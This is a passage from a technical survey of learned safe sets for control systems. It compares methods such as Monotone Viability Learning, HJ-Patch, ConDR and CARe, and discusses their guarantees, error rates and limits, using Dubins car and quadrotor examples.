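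The drawback is that V is exactly zero throughout the kernel, which is why Tabbara and colleagues dropped the discount for the problem of staying safe forever. Choi and colleagues (2023) describe the same drawback for this kind of discounted function and point out that its slope is also zero in the kernel, so a safety filter cannot use it to restrict the controls.

In the continuous-time running example with λ = 1, the discounted function V is zero on [-1/2, 1/2] and (|x| - 1/2)/1.5 for 1/2 ≤ |x| ≤ 2. The undiscounted function jumps from -1/2 to 1 at the kernel's boundary, and a continuous network cannot reproduce that jump. V is continuous, but at the doomed state x = 0.51 it is only 0.0067 higher than in the kernel.

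Suppose we know that a network approximates this function to within 0.01. We could then certify a state as safe only if its learned value were at most -0.01. The true value is never negative, so a state could pass only if the network underestimated its value by the full 0.01. If we accept every state with a learned value up to 0.01, we keep the whole kernel but may also accept unsafe states as far out as 0.53.

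In practice, iteration from g approaches the plateau from below, so the sign is still informative after finitely many rounds, but the values become tiny. After 100 rounds with σ = 0.1, the exact value at x = 0, the safest state, is -e^(-10), or about -0.00005.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a Dubins car that must avoid an obstacle. Their plot shows the learned zero level matching that of a long-horizon level-set computation well, but they give no error figure. They also say that nobody has proved that the iteration converges when each round includes fitting a network, because the fit might not preserve the contraction.

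### Learning the set with yes-or-no labels

Wang and Zhang avoid shrinking values by learning set membership directly. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning, is based on the nested recursion from the first section, whose sets converge to the viability kernel. To prove convergence, they consider a state that the recursion never removes. In each round, the actions that lead from this state back into the remaining set form a nonempty compact set, which contains the next round's set of actions. All these sets therefore share an action, which leads to a state that is also never removed.

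The learned version uses only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and whether a violation occurred. Each round has four steps:

1. Label a transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state belongs to the previous round's set. Otherwise label it 0.
2. Train a network to estimate, for each state, the probability that a recorded action earns the label 1. The loss gives positive labels 199 times the weight of negative ones, and a calibration step then corrects the probabilities.
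3. Keep the states in the previous set whose estimated probability is at least p_min, which is 0.1 in the experiments.
4. Also keep every recorded state that was followed by at least k safe transitions, where k is the number of the round. In a deterministic system, the recording itself proves that such a state can stay safe for k steps.

The labels are always 0 or 1, so the signal does not fade as the horizon grows. However, the question is now whether recorded actions work often enough, rather than whether some action works. In the running example with recorded actions spread evenly over [-1/2, 1/2], only the control -1/2 holds the state at x = 1/2, so the success probability there is zero. Even if the network's probability estimates were perfect, p_min = 0.1 would shrink the result to [-0.4, 0.4].

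A second theorem says when the learned set is safe. Let C be a subset of K in which, at every state, the recorded behaviour stays in C with probability at least α. Suppose the network never overestimates a probability by more than ε₊ or underestimates one by more than ε₋. If

**ε₊ < p_min ≤ α - ε₋,**

then after every round k the learned set contains C and lies inside the true k-step set. In the limit, it lies between C and the kernel. The first inequality ensures that a state with no successful action fails the threshold, and the second that every state in C passes. In the running example, C = [-0.3, 0.3] has α = 0.2, so with p_min = 0.1 the network may underestimate by up to 0.1 and overestimate by slightly less.

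In every round, these bounds must hold at every state in the previous round's set, but the training procedure does not check them. The theorem also requires deterministic transitions. After a finite number of rounds, it guarantees safety for only that many steps.

### Why the most accurate set was not the safest

Wang and Zhang test the method on a Dubins car that drives at speed 1 and must avoid a disc of radius 0.8. The training data are 200,000 transitions of 0.1 time units each. The reference is a numerical solution on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points. They compare the method with fitted value iteration, which uses the sign-preserving discount and is given the equations of motion, and with FISOR, which learns a discounted value from the same recorded data. The table gives averages over three training runs.

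| | Monotone Viability Learning | Fitted value iteration | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | 99.34% | 99.07% | 94.48% |
| Unsafe states called safe | 0.42% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| Safe states called unsafe | 0.62% | 0.91% | 5.52% |
| Training time | 46 s | 2,985 s | 84 s |

The overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It penalises accepting an unsafe state and rejecting a safe one equally, although only the first mistake is dangerous. Judging from the percentages, the 60,000 test states included roughly ten safe ones for every unsafe one. Monotone Viability Learning made the fewest mistakes overall but accepted the most unsafe states. It accepted about 20 unsafe states and rejected about 340 safe ones. Fitted value iteration accepted about 10 and rejected about 500, while FISOR accepted none and rejected about 3,000.

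The difference between 0.42 and 0.21 per cent is uncertain because the first figure has a standard deviation of 0.28 over the three runs. A rate of 0.00 per cent also does not prove that FISOR's set is safe. If a random sample of 5,000 unsafe states contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Exact discounting with the recursion of Fisac and colleagues makes the accepted set too large. Discounting therefore does not make a learned set cautious in general, and the shrinkage in FISOR's set probably comes from how FISOR fits its data. FISOR was not always as cautious in the 17 simulated robot and driving tasks that Wang and Zhang also tested. It exceeded the limit on safety costs in one task, while Monotone Viability Learning met the limit in all 17.

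Monotone Viability Learning averaged about 0.3 to 0.4 cost units per episode, which met the limit of 10 but still included some violations. When its classifier rejects a proposed action, the program picks the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost without checking whether the classifier would accept it.

### How errors spread

A wrongly removed state is never restored, and its removal may cause other states to be removed. In the earlier system whose state circles the origin, each state has only one possible successor. If one round wrongly removes a state on a safe circle, the next round removes the state one step before it, and the removals continue around the circle. In the running example, no further removals follow, because the controller can also keep the state within any smaller interval around zero.

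If a state is wrongly kept, the states that lead to it may be kept as well. Later rounds can remove the first state and then the others, but only if a later network classifies the first state correctly before training stops.

Wang and Zhang protect recorded safe states because of this asymmetry. Without the protection, their controllers earned less reward and had higher safety costs on eight of the tasks. But the protection guards only against wrongly removing safe states, which mainly reduces usefulness. It doesn't guard against wrongly accepting unsafe states, which reduces safety. In the Dubins results, the method rejected the fewest safe states and accepted the most unsafe ones, which is consistent with this design.

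### Patching a learned value function

If a learned function is wrong only in places, one can repair those places instead of computing V everywhere. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-Patch, an algorithm that copies the learned function onto a grid and works only near the boundary, where the function is zero. At each grid point there, HJ-Patch updates the value if no control can stop that value from rising. It then keeps the points whose values changed, adds their neighbours and repeats until no points near the boundary are left to update.

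If the algorithm terminates, its result is provably the viability kernel of the set that the network originally accepted. As with the equation of Mitchell and colleagues, the algorithm never adds back a safe state that the starting function rejects, and the original set must lie inside K.

The proof applies only to the grid points, so safety between them depends on a fine enough grid. In each experiment, a safety filter based on the function overrides a controller that would otherwise cause failures.

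| System | Failures with the original function | After patching | After updating the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2 variables, damaged function | 51% | 0% | |
| Quadrotor, 4 variables | 66.1% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

The quadrotor functions are neural networks, and the two quadrotor rows use different controllers. With six variables, patching took about a hundredth of the computation of a full update and gave better results, probably because the grid was too coarse for either method's guarantee to hold. With a second controller, the full update raised the failure rate from 2.3 to 6.1 per cent, while patching lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Tonkens and colleagues suggest adding a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing, as the inner approximations in an earlier section do. Without this disturbance, patching usually helps but does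 not certify safety between grid points.

### From a small residual to a proof

DeepReach, an influential method for learning V over a finite horizon, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and times. The remaining error in the equation is called the residual. For a learned function W and no disturbance, it is

r = -∂W/∂T + min over u of ⟨∇W, f(x, u)⟩.

Suppose that W is smooth, equals g at T = 0 and is never below g. If r is at most δ everywhere, the true value satisfies

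**V(x, T) ≤ W(x, T) + δT.**

Every state with W ≤ -δT can then stay in K until time T, provided that an optimal control exists when V is exactly zero. *ConDR* proves this with a disturbance included. Its network adds T times a positive output to g, so W meets the two conditions by construction. The loss function targets a residual of at most -ε, so small errors still leave the residual negative. The exact solution of this shifted problem is at most εT above V.

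In tests with up to 13 state variables and a horizon of 1, *ConDR* accepted fewer unsafe states than DeepReach and led to fewer collisions. When all the methods missed unsafe states at the same rate, *ConDR* had the smallest unsafe sets, so it did not simply reject more states. However, these tests do not show that δ holds everywhere, and a finite sample can only estimate it.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* closes this gap with an SMT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of formulas or proves that none exists. The solver either proves a bound on the residual over the whole region or finds a point that violates it, which is then added to the training data. The proof holds as long as the equations of motion are correct.

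The term δT limits this approach over long horizons. In the slow version of the running example, g itself can serve as the learned function, with a residual of at most 0.005 inside K. At the doomed state 0.55, g is -0.45, so the bound correctly certifies safety for 90 time units, although the state can stay in K for about 230. But because g is never below -1, the bound cannot certify any state for longer than 200 time units, even x = 0, where the state can rest forever.

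The newest bounds have the same feature. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) bounds a value function from above and below, with errors proportional to the remaining time. When a neural network performs the calculation, the final residual can have either sign, so it still has to be verified, along with the conditions at the final time and at the edges of the region. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) bounds the error for an infinite-horizon problem by comparing the residual with a running cost, which the safety problem lacks.

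Other methods check the learned set after training. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, offer two such checks for states that can reach a target safely despite bounded disturbances. Both give deterministic guarantees and can run while a robot moves. The team tested the approach on a racing drone with 12 state variables. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) alternates between verifying a network and retraining it on counterexamples from a systematic search of the state space. It starts from a learned model of the controlled system, so its proofs apply to that model.

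### What a statistical guarantee covers

When a proof would take too much computation, sampling can bound the share of the learned set that is unsafe. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) estimates DeepReach's error from samples and shrinks the safe set accordingly. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows a few failures among the samples, which weakens the guarantee. It also shows that its two statistical methods are equivalent.

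If 1,000 random starting states from a fixed set all stay safe, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that less than 0.7 per cent of the set fails the same test. If five fail, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

| Work | Kind of result for the trained network |
|---|---|
| *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* | Proof, when the solver succeeds |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Proof for the states that pass the check |
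| *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* | Proof about the learned model, when verification succeeds |
| Tonkens and colleagues | Proof at grid points if the algorithm terminates, test scores between them |
| The sampling methods of 2022 and 2023 | Probability statement |
| *ConDR* | Test scores, or a probability statement if sampling estimates δ |
| Wang and Zhang | Test scores |
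| El-Hajj and colleagues | Visual comparison with a reference solution |

A probability statement applies to randomly drawn starting states, but a system behind a safety filter does not visit states at random. If its main controller keeps pushing it outwards, the system spends much of its time at the edge of the accepted set, where a learned boundary is most likely to be wrong. If the learned set in the running example is [-0.5005, 0.5005], only 0.1 per cent of it is doomed, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 random starts all miss that part.
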